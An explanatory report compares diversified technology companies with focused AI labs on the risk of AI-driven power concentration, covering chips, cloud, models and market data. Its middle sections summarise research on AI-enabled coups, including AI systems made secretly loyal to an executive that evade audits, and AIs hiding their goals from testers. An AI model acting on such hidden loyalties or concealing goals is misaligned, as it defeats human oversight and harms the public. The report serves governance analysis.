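# Do diversified technology companies or specialised AI labs pose the greater risk of concentrating power?

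## What kinds of company are being compared, and what is the risk?

A small number of American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and own much of the computing power that runs them. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were large and profitable before the current wave of AI began. They earn their money from businesses such as advertising, software, retail and data centres, and spend part of it on AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are younger and do little besides build AI models. Researchers who study AI governance worry that a company of either kind could use advanced AI to gain power that governments, rivals and the public could no longer check. They call the general problem power concentration, meaning a shift of economic, political, military or informational control to one actor or a small group.

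### The four layers

Supplying AI to the public takes four stages, or layers. Chips are the processors that do the calculations. One example is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google began developing more than a decade ago to speed up web search, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). Cloud computing means data centres full of such chips, which their owner can use or rent out, as Amazon does through Amazon Web Services (AWS). A model is the trained AI system, such as Anthropic's Claude. Distribution is how a model reaches users. Google, for example, can build its AI into Android phones and its search page.

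A company that owns the chip layer nearly always owns only the chip's design. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI chips as a hedge against Nvidia, the dominant supplier, but Amazon has turned to TSMC, Marvell and Intel for silicon, as Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) reported. A company that owns the cloud layer may run data centres for its own use, so that it doesn't have to rent them from others, or it may rent them out to customers, who may be its competitors.

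### Who owns what

A diversified incumbent is a large technology company whose established businesses fund its AI work. A focused lab is a company whose main business is building frontier models, the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A full-stack company owns chips, cloud, frontier models and consumer distribution. The table describes the situation in late 2026, except where a cell gives an earlier date.

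| Company | Class | Chips | Cloud | Models | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Diversified incumbent | TPUs, for its own use and for sale | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android |
| Microsoft | Diversified incumbent | Own designs (2025) | Azure | None of its own at the frontier; relied on OpenAI (mid-2025) | Windows, Microsoft 365 |
| Amazon | Diversified incumbent | Trainium | AWS | Own models, weak (mid-2025) | AWS, Alexa, Amazon.com |
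| Meta | Diversified incumbent | Own designs | Own data centres | Own models, middling (mid-2025) | Meta's apps |
| OpenAI | Focused lab | First own chip, due in use by the end of 2026 | Relies on partners | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Focused lab | Planned | Rents from others | Claude | Own products, plus resale by cloud companies |
| SpaceX with xAI | Neither | Planned | Colossus, largely for rent | Grok | X |

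Only Alphabet has a firm entry in every column. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) rated its infrastructure the best among the large technology companies and described it as integrated from chips through networking to models. Alphabet has since started selling TPUs to selected outside customers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026).

The entries for the other incumbents' models also come from Stratechery, which in mid-2025 gave Microsoft "None", Amazon "Poor" and Meta "OK". These are the least reliable entries in the table, because they are one analyst's judgement and more than a year old in a fast-changing field. The infrastructure entries are more reliable. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's article relaying figures from the research group Epoch AI, put Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 1,632 megawatts of live computing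 power in October 2026 and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana at 910. The evidence for Meta's chips is weaker. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) lists Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Google as companies with a custom-chip strategy.

Anthropic owns the least. It runs Claude on four families of chips, which Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD design, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team to design its own chips (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*), but that team is some way from producing a working chip.

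### Where the two classes strain

Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, does much the same work as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is part of a diversified incumbent. Google bought the original DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Brain research team in 2023. On Stratechery's 2025 grades, the incumbents other than Google's parent, Alphabet, look well behind on models, so an average across all incumbents can depend heavily on whether Alphabet is included.

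Elon Musk's group fits neither class. His AI company xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger* (2026). SpaceX resembles an incumbent in that its Starlink satellite-internet business has helped to pay for its AI work, but AI is no longer a sideline. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reported that AI brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by its own accounts. Most of that AI revenue comes from renting data centres to developers such as Anthropic and Google. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) called the business "closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's", and judged that rivals had overshadowed Grok, the group's own model.

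The group may also change soon. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, have set up committees of independent directors to study a merger, and Teslarati's *Tesla and SpaceX merger talks hit a new stage* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an announcement could come as early as December 2026. The two companies are jointly developing a chip plant, Terafab. Musk expects test chips from it in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028, according to the Russian-language report *Крупнейшая сделка в истории* (2026). That schedule is very uncertain for a new chip plant, but if he keeps to it, the group would hold something in all four columns within two years.

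OpenAI is adding layers too. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a processor for running models, which OpenAI described as an expansion of its "full-stack platform, from products to models and now to chips". That description leaves out the cloud, and according to the same announcement, data centre partners will deploy the chips. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026), OpenAI's head of hardware said that the chip would serve OpenAI's own needs for a good while, though he did not rule out a wider rollout. OpenAI also intends to buy Google's chips, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' report.

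The classes also overlap through contracts and shareholdings. In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The labels are still useful because they distinguish companies that could lose their whole AI business and still be rich from those that could not. For most questions about power, though, it is more useful to look at which layers a company holds and which it has to rent.

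### What would count as extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship could carry out their will even when others resisted. On this view, power is always over somebody, so a company with a trillion dollars has little power over a government that can fine it, break it up or buy from someone else.

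Plenty of ordinary situations involve concentrated power, and Stead and Hobbs accept that monopolies and repressive states already do severe harm. They keep the word "extreme" for a scenario in which three things are all true:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
- The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
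- The disempowerment becomes entrenched in the structure of society, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

For each part they list several routes. An actor might acquire power through better access to models or to chips and data centres, or by combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. Open access to a product may not prevent concentration. In one of their examples, a developer lets everybody use its AI and still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works. The disempowerment can be political, economic or military, or can come through control of information. Power can become entrenched if a society comes to depend on systems it cannot replace, or if workers and soldiers lose the leverage they had while their cooperation was necessary. A leader with loyal AI systems may also stop needing the senior colleagues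 who could once have refused an order or removed him.

Corvane, an invented company, sells AI software for public administration. Its model handles tax, pensions and procurement better than any rival's, and the governments of more than half the world's people buy it. AI has enabled Corvane to acquire power, but so far nobody has lost anything, and people get their tax refunds sooner.

Then several parliaments draft laws to let auditors inspect Corvane's systems. Corvane tells the finance ministries that it may have to suspend service in the month when pensions are due, and the parliaments drop the drafts. Over the next few years Corvane's lawyers write the rules on public data, and then the budget rules, and Corvane repeats its warning whenever a minister objects. The company has now disempowered a majority, because people still vote but the governments they elect can no longer decide anything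 that Corvane cares about.

Whether Corvane's power is entrenched depends on whether a new government could switch away from it. If the ministries still have trained clerks and their old software, or a competitor sells something nearly as good, a new government can switch within a year or two, and the affair is remembered as a scandal. If the ministries have dismissed the clerks, the competitors have closed, and Corvane's own AI designs each new version faster than any newcomer could, an elected government has nothing to switch to. Corvane meets the whole definition only in the second case.

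The definition sets a high bar, perhaps awkwardly high. A company that permanently dominated one medium-sized country would not meet it, because the definition requires a majority of people, though this would still be a serious problem for most of those living there. The definition is useful for identifying the worst risks but less useful for deciding when to act, because by the time its third part is plainly true, no one can do anything about it.

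### Market power, political power and the will to use them

Economists define market power as a company's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing much business, and competition authorities exist largely to deal with it. Corvane had market power when its customers could not easily leave. Political power is influence over the rules themselves, including those that bind the company, and Corvane had it once it could stop a law. Companies often have one kind of power without the other. A water company may have every household in a city as a customer and still charge only what the regulator allows, while a newspaper owner can sway an election with far less revenue than a supermarket chain has.

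Market power becomes more dangerous when its holder converts it into political power, and this can happen quietly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that writes about global risks, the researcher Rose Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States has no coup and still holds elections, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes and shapes what people believe. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows why a comparison of companies has to consider political power separately from sales.

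The capacity to misuse AI is also distinct from the willingness to do so. Stead and Hobbs stress that power causes harm only when somebody uses it in a way that disempowers others. Capacity depends on things outsiders can partly observe, such as chips, data centres, users and model quality. Willingness depends on the people in charge, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone can overrule them.

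There is a good case for giving capacity more weight. Intentions are hard to verify, companies have reason to describe their own favourably, and a chief executive with good principles may have a successor without them. But a ranking by capacity alone would be little more than a list of the largest companies, and many large institutions never attempt the enormous damage they could do. Banks could freeze their customers' accounts, but law, self-interest and habit stop them, and those restraints may be stronger in one AI company than in another. Capacity and willingness therefore have to be judged separately. Willingness also need not involve malice, since large-scale loss of income from work, one of the routes on Stead and Hobbs's list, could come about while every company involved was only trying to sell a good product.

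Revenue and market share are mostly measures of capacity, and poor ones. For example, Heffernan, relaying a press report, put Anthropic's rent for one of SpaceX's data centres at $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, it alone supplied about half of SpaceX's AI revenue. That revenue is good evidence that SpaceX is an important landlord, but weak evidence about Grok. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its filing, but Hindustan Times reported that 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies compete with Anthropic and also supply its computing power, so much of its revenue depends on their cooperation.

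Market share is also a misleading measure of power. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, which gives Nvidia a great deal of influence over who can build what. But one analyst pointed out in Mint's report that a customer such as Anthropic, which can move its work between four kinds of chip, has a stronger bargaining position than that share suggests. A low share can be even more misleading. A company that kept its most capable model for its own use would get no sales revenue or market share from it, but might still gain more power from that model than from everything it sold.

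## How could a company use AI to gain lasting power?

Researchers describe two main ways to turn very good AI into power that nobody can take back. In a sudden seizure, a small group takes control illegitimately, using AI capabilities that others lack. In gradual entrenchment, mostly legal steps make a company so indispensable and influential that others can no longer check it.

### Sudden seizure

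Most coups need many people to cooperate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk at the research institute Forethought, explained why in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so during a coup most of them side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters mainly have to persuade each officer that the others have already given in, which is why they try to take over the radio station. A small part of an army can succeed this way even if the rest would have preferred the old government. This rarely works in an established democracy, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Even successful plotters need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

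Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. They mean systems much more capable than those available when they published in April 2025. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and its owner could run millions of copies. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to stage such a coup, and they discuss three developments that would make one easier.

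The simplest way is to use an AI workforce that obeys one person, where human staff might have refused an order or warned the public. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a leading company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also want ethical limits, but management rejects them on the grounds that they would harm productivity. A head of state has a reasonable argument for a similar arrangement in the army, since he is often its formal commander.

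A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. The system would work competently for a ministry or an army while secretly serving that person or group. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to be responsible for one. In 2025 it would have been very hard to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anybody noticing. Davidson and his co-authors expect this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people would watch the work and each loyal generation could make its successor loyal.

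Exclusive access means control of AI capabilities that rivals, governments and the public cannot use. It can arise if only a few projects remain at the frontier. Forethought gives several reasons to expect this: training costs are rising fast, a project that automates its own research could pull away from the others, and a government might merge the projects for security. Exclusive access can also arise inside a project. Companies use new models internally for months before they release them. As models become more dangerous, companies are likely to give fewer employees unrestricted use, but a chief executive could insist on an exception for himself. Once AI does the research, few human researchers may still need access.

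A company could first gain a long lead by automating its own research. Its leader would keep unrestricted access to the best models while others lost it, and would have those models build secretly loyal successors. Governments and armies would buy the successors because nothing else was as good, and nobody outside the company would have tools strong enough to find the hidden loyalty. The leader could then use the systems to take control, or just to ensure that certain orders are ignored.

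Most of the military coups that Forethought describes need the armed forces to have deployed autonomous weapons already, but one does not. In that scenario, a company automates its staff's work, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. This path is the most speculative because it requires a company to make years of technological progress in months, but it is also the one that begins with a situation competition authorities would recognise.

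Developers have rules against such uses of AI. For example, *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who want to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit assisting the illegitimate concentration of power. Forethought recommends such rules, along with audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of the strongest capabilities, but accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards.

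It is unclear whether a company or a president is better placed to gain lasting power through AI. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson said that a company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in their development. However, a president can argue in public that the army's AI should obey him. A company's leader has no such claim, so the AI's loyalty to that leader would have to stay hidden, and somebody might discover it years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors would review their designs. Davidson thought these obstacles might be insurmountable. If he is right, the need for secrecy is the weak point of a company's route, and outside inspection is more useful against companies than against presidents.

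### The chief executive who becomes dictator

In October 2025 Kastner, then on a training programme for AI safety researchers, turned these ideas into a story about an invented company called OpenBrain, published as the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts of AI development. The story rests on four assumptions:

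- Developers learn in time how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which researchers call solving alignment.
- Checking what goals an AI system has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company, in one country, has a commanding lead.
- The chief executive of that company wants power and takes his chance when it comes.

The story begins in the summer of 2027, when OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government is about to push him aside and has the company's AI made secretly loyal to him. As many people would advise, the government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special privileges, but the committee relies on the same AI for advice. By early 2028 OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and it helps persuade the government to combine the country's computing power in a single project. The AI spreads through the economy and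 the armed forces, where it quietly helps the chief executive's reputation and harms his opponents'. Without needing a coup, he becomes the power behind a president who takes his advice on everything important. What began as a seizure of power therefore ends up looking much like entrenchment.

The AI Futures Project team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over by themselves. The guesses would be higher if they included small groups. Without that assumption, the chance is lower. Somebody who put the chance of AI takeover at 30% would multiply the range by 0.7, which gives about 1.4% to 14%. The team published no calculation behind the lowest or highest guess, which differ by a factor of ten, but even 2% would be alarming for an outcome this bad. The range covers the chief executives of all AI companies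 together, so it does not help show which kind of company is more dangerous.

Kastner admits that two of the assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the company can hardly be sure that it has instilled the right ones, and the chief executive cannot distinguish a loyal AI from one that is using him. Many safety researchers doubt that developers will solve alignment in time. Kastner also thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from acquiring bad goals by accident.

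Some people in the industry have taken the assumption about a power-hungry chief executive seriously. Kastner cites emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In one, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks). He shared a worry that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind could create one, and he warned against giving OpenAI a structure that would let one person do the same. Fear of a lab inside a diversified company was thus part of the reason for founding OpenAI, a specialised lab.

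One reader of the scenario doubted that slightly biased media and slight sabotage could raise a chief executive's odds of ruling the world more than tenfold, and even a tenfold increase would leave the odds small because they start out tiny. The reader also thought TikTok could not have put a candidate friendly to Beijing into power a few years ago, even if it had tried. Kastner replied that the AI in the story is far better at politics than any person, tailors its influence to each individual, and works for a man who already has fame and position. The reader then accepted that manipulation by an AI with such extreme political skill would probably succeed, but remained unsure how much the AI in the story could do.

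Another reader saw plenty of research on changing the opinions of large groups but none on getting particular people to take particular actions. This gap is serious because the plot depends on what a president, a committee and a few generals decide to do.

The plotter also takes a risk, because an AI that has learned to hide the chief executive's goals from testers could hide its own as well. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a version of this with Davidson, suggesting that the head of a lab, whose life is presumably comfortable, might not accept even a one in twenty chance of being betrayed. Davidson was not convinced, because companies may release powerful models despite such risks, and training a model to be loyal to someone need not make it much less trustworthy to that person. But he conceded that a plotter would have to spread the AI through the armed forces faster than rivals spread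 theirs, and that a company worried about its AI's real goals would hesitate to do that.

These objections weaken the story but don't refute it. The story depends most on the commanding lead, since Kastner agrees that if several teams stayed close together, a single group would find it harder to act against everyone else.

### Gradual entrenchment

Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told 80,000 Hours that she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are. Both also worry about wealth and about how well the public understands events, but she sees more value than he does in giving these extra attention. Any such process would have a long way to go. She notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

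Her account begins with economic dependence. Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. These people have some control over what their employers do because they can strike or leave. Even a billionaire cannot quickly find a million people with the right skills and get them to work well together. With capable AI, a company could run more copies of a system as long as it had the chips, and could use the profits to buy more chips. Workers would lose their leverage, and the company could do more as its wealth grew.

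Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for revenue. States that rely on oil or diamonds often treat their people badly, because they don't need a productive population to tax. Hadshar gave rough figures for the share of state revenue that comes from oil: 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it had oil, or perhaps because 30% was too small a share to do much damage. If the share is what matters, a country that drew nearly all its revenue from AI would be at risk. The comparison rests on very few cases, however, and Gulf rulers control their oil, whereas a government that taxed private AI companies would depend on property it didn't control, which would give the companies bargaining power.

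That dependence gives a company political influence. The 80,000 Hours profile illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029, a few months before its rivals. The American government puts all AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the computing power for AI in the United States, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict economic collapse, and the attempt to block the merger fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives could take full control of the council but see no need to.

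Apex also benefits because hardly anybody can see what is going on. Hadshar calls this epistemic interference, meaning the loss of people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interests. Some of this can happen without a plot, because companies may reveal little about their best models and events may move too quickly for people to follow without AI assistance. The assistants they rely on may be biased towards the companies that made them, either by design or through careless training. A company could also run deliberate campaigns, such as lobbying each member of Congress individually with offers of money and expert help for re-election.

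Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, was sceptical. She cited research by Hugo Mercier and others finding that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets and are harder to mislead than many assume. She also doubted that anyone would trust ChatGPT on the subject of OpenAI. Hadshar answered that news habits will change once most people learn about the world through AI, and that journalists and judges matter more than the average reader because they are supposed to notice abuses. She agreed that AI could also make it much easier to find out what is true. Her profile calls this part of the argument the least studied and says that it probably could not cause extreme concentration alone. Her larger claim, in Qureshi's summary, is that the dynamics compound, because people without economic leverage resist less and confused people fail to notice, which makes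 a power grab easier.

Opposition might prevent this, since almost nobody wants it to happen, and even most of the rich and powerful would lose influence. But Hadshar thinks they may notice too late, or be content with the money, since anyone who owns capital could become far richer. 80,000 Hours also lists ways power could stay distributed: AI might improve less than expected, competition might keep good models available to everyone, or existing institutions might redistribute the gains.

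*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for such arguments, which is whether they explain both how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Hadshar explains well how influence grows, but her account of why nobody corrects it is weaker. Her best reason is that strikes and uprisings stop working, but this applies only once AI has replaced nearly all workers and soldiers. Before then, she says, manual workers could temporarily gain bargaining power because their jobs are harder to automate. She also expects governments to make some effort to redistribute wealth. A company would therefore have to become indispensable before voters and legislators used their remaining leverage.

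Slower AI progress would make the most dramatic seizures of power less likely, but it would not remove the risk of entrenchment. Some scenarios, such as the secret robot army, need an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. So does what Davidson calls outgrowing the world, in which a single company or country grows faster than everybody else for so long that it ends up with almost all economic output. Hadshar thinks that control of information could matter more if progress is slower, because that kind of influence takes time to build.

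### Two bodies of research

AI safety writers have produced most of the work on sudden seizures of power, and they tend to see the threat in whoever leads a frontier project. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the subject in 2025, and *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names Forethought and two smaller groups as the main organisations. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, and Kastner drew heavily on the report and thanked all three of its authors for comments. These works are therefore closer to one argument developed in several places than to independent findings, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

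Scholars of competition and political economy tend to worry about the owners of infrastructure. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how customers adapt their data, software and staff to one company's systems and then find it too expensive to leave. The company's terms of service begin to work like laws nobody voted for, which Marciniak calls private governance. He sees the greatest danger where a service is important to people's lives, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Having several models to choose from offers little protection if they all run on the same cloud or chips.

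*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, supports this emphasis. It found that concentration increases from models back towards the inputs they depend on, although most research and regulation has focused on models. It also draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, one anonymous participant warned that incumbents could use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze new labs until they closed or sold themselves, though this was not a finding of the whole group. The two literatures are not cleanly divided, since Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) takes a political-economy view but still locates the danger in companies that control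 the models.

The two groups disagree partly because they study different routes to power. A seizure depends on having a capability before others do, and the leader of a frontier project gets it first. Entrenchment depends on customers who cannot leave, and the owner of a cloud or an operating system may have many of them without having the best model. The groups propose different remedies for the same reason. Safety writers want auditors to search models for secret loyalties, which would do little about a ministry's dependence on its supplier. Marciniak wants more public research capacity and systems that work together so that customers can switch, but neither would expose a secret loyalty. More government oversight would make a takeover by a company harder, but it might help an official who wanted to attempt one.

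Safety writers and political economists also rely on different evidence. Safety writers reason about AI that does not yet exist, so the outcomes they describe are extreme and their probabilities are guesses. Political economists can observe contracts and markets, but the harms they document fall far short of what Stead and Hobbs mean by extreme concentration. Marciniak says that concentration alone does not prove that anyone's rights have suffered.

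The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly a lead in AI would make a company independent of its suppliers. A lab that rents its data centres depends on their owners, who could raise the rent or refuse to renew the lease. The owners would soon lose this leverage if the lab's models could earn trillions of dollars or design much better chips within months, but they would keep it if rivals usually catch up before that happens. A company with both a frontier model and its own infrastructure would give both sides reason to worry.

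The table lists what a company would need on each route. Nobody has seen a company complete either route, so the entries are based on argument.

| Requirement | Sudden seizure | Gradual entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | Large, and long enough to act before others can detect or match the capability | Helpful but not essential; a product that customers cannot easily replace is enough |
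| Compute | Enough to run a huge AI workforce under a few people's control, without a supplier who can cut it off | Enough to serve customers who come to depend on it; ownership also gives power over competitors |
| Secrecy | Essential for a company's leader, who has no legal claim to command an army or a government | Mostly unnecessary, since the steps are largely legal, though public confusion helps |
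| Distribution | Needed inside governments and armed forces, unless the company builds its own weapons | Needed widely, among the public, businesses and government departments |
| Political access | Useful for winning contracts and sidelining rivals; less important if the group can use force | Essential, because the company must influence the rules that could restrain it |

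## What does owning chips and cloud let a company do to its rivals?

AI labs that rent data centres often do so from companies that sell competing models. Whether those companies would use the lab's dependence against it depends mostly on how easily the lab could switch providers and how much money they would lose if it left.

### How concentrated is each layer?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. Four companies with 25% each give 2,500, while one company with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

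*Artificial Intelligence*, the supply-chain study that found concentration increasing towards the raw inputs, rates the layers on this scale using data as of July 2026.

| Layer | What the figure counts | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Models released in 2025 | Not given | About 490 |
| Frontier models in use | Traffic on one platform, July 2026 | 19% (largest provider) | About 1,150 |
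| Cloud | Revenue, 2025 | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Market share, 2025 | About 57% (largest supplier) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market share, 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Number of makers | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

The figure of 490 for developers is the least informative because it is based on a count of the 164 frontier models released in 2025. A developer with ten minor models has ten times the share of a developer with one model that is better than all of them. About twenty equal developers would produce the same score, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier led by a handful of companies. The figure also doesn't measure revenue. If two companies each took 40% of customers' spending on models, an index based on revenue would be at least 3,200, however many models other companies released.

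The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Chinese AI developers accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic, which is probably far from their share of the whole market.

The cloud figure covers cloud infrastructure in general, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. An index of 1,410 corresponds to about seven equal suppliers, but a lab that needs a million advanced chips has fewer to choose from. The study also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone does not reliably measure market power, because a company can gain share by being better than its rivals.

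None of the AI companies in this comparison owns the most concentrated stages of the chip supply chain, since even those that design their own chips pay other companies to make them.

### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it?

Chip ownership measures a company's share of AI computing power more directly than cloud revenue does. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, which Epoch AI attributes to the TPUs Google designs itself.

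Chip use is distributed differently from chip ownership. The table gives both in millions of H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The ownership figures are Epoch AI's estimates, as reported by longform.social. The usage estimates, with 90% confidence intervals, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Company | AI compute owned | Used by its frontier lab, December 2025 |
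|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The most of any company | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | About 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | About 2.25 | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | No estimate |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) |
| SpaceX with xAI | Most of what xAI used | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) |

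OpenAI, which owned hardly any chips, may have used slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, although the estimated ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google owns far more chips than DeepMind uses, but it also needs them for search, advertising and cloud customers. Up to the end of 2025, renting chips did not keep OpenAI from working on the same scale as DeepMind, whose parent company owns the most.

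There was also plenty of computing power that frontier labs did not use. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's working supply at 10% to 15% and thought that the leading labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. That leaves room for a lab to find another supplier, though there will be less if the labs keep growing faster than the total supply, as Epoch expects them to in 2026.

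Companies differ in how much they spend on computing power and in how much of it they own. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and much of this is rent. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. If its models disappoint, Meta will still own much of what it bought and can use the chips to choose which advertisements to show.

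### Other profits and cheaper compute

An incumbent can fund years of unprofitable AI work with money from its older businesses. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that this means the large cloud companies win either way: if computing power stays scarce, they control the supply, and if models become cheap, their costs fall and they can put AI into products people already use.

The argument is correct that cloud owners have several ways to make money from AI. It is less convincing about who will hold power, because it treats opposite developments as leading to the same winner. It also rested partly on the view that AI had little market demand, which looks much weaker now. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, which drew on the company's filing for its initial public offering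 (IPO).

Even so, a lab growing that quickly needs outside funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent with notes whose interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A debt that compounds at 9% doubles in about eight years. A company with large advertising profits can avoid borrowing on such terms.

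An owner also gets computing power at cost, while a tenant pays the owner's profit margin on top. This matters more when compute is a larger share of the tenant's costs. If compute makes up 60% of a lab's costs, a 10% increase in the price of compute raises its total costs by 6%. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies, each adding its own margin, charges more and sells less than a single company that owns the whole chain. An incumbent could therefore benefit customers by offering cheaper AI than a lab, and in doing so make it hard for the lab to survive.

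The large labs do not pay list prices for cloud services. The best evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, which ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Staff found that some of the labs' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but they did not know how these compared with the discounts other big customers had negotiated privately.

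### When does cutting off a rival pay?

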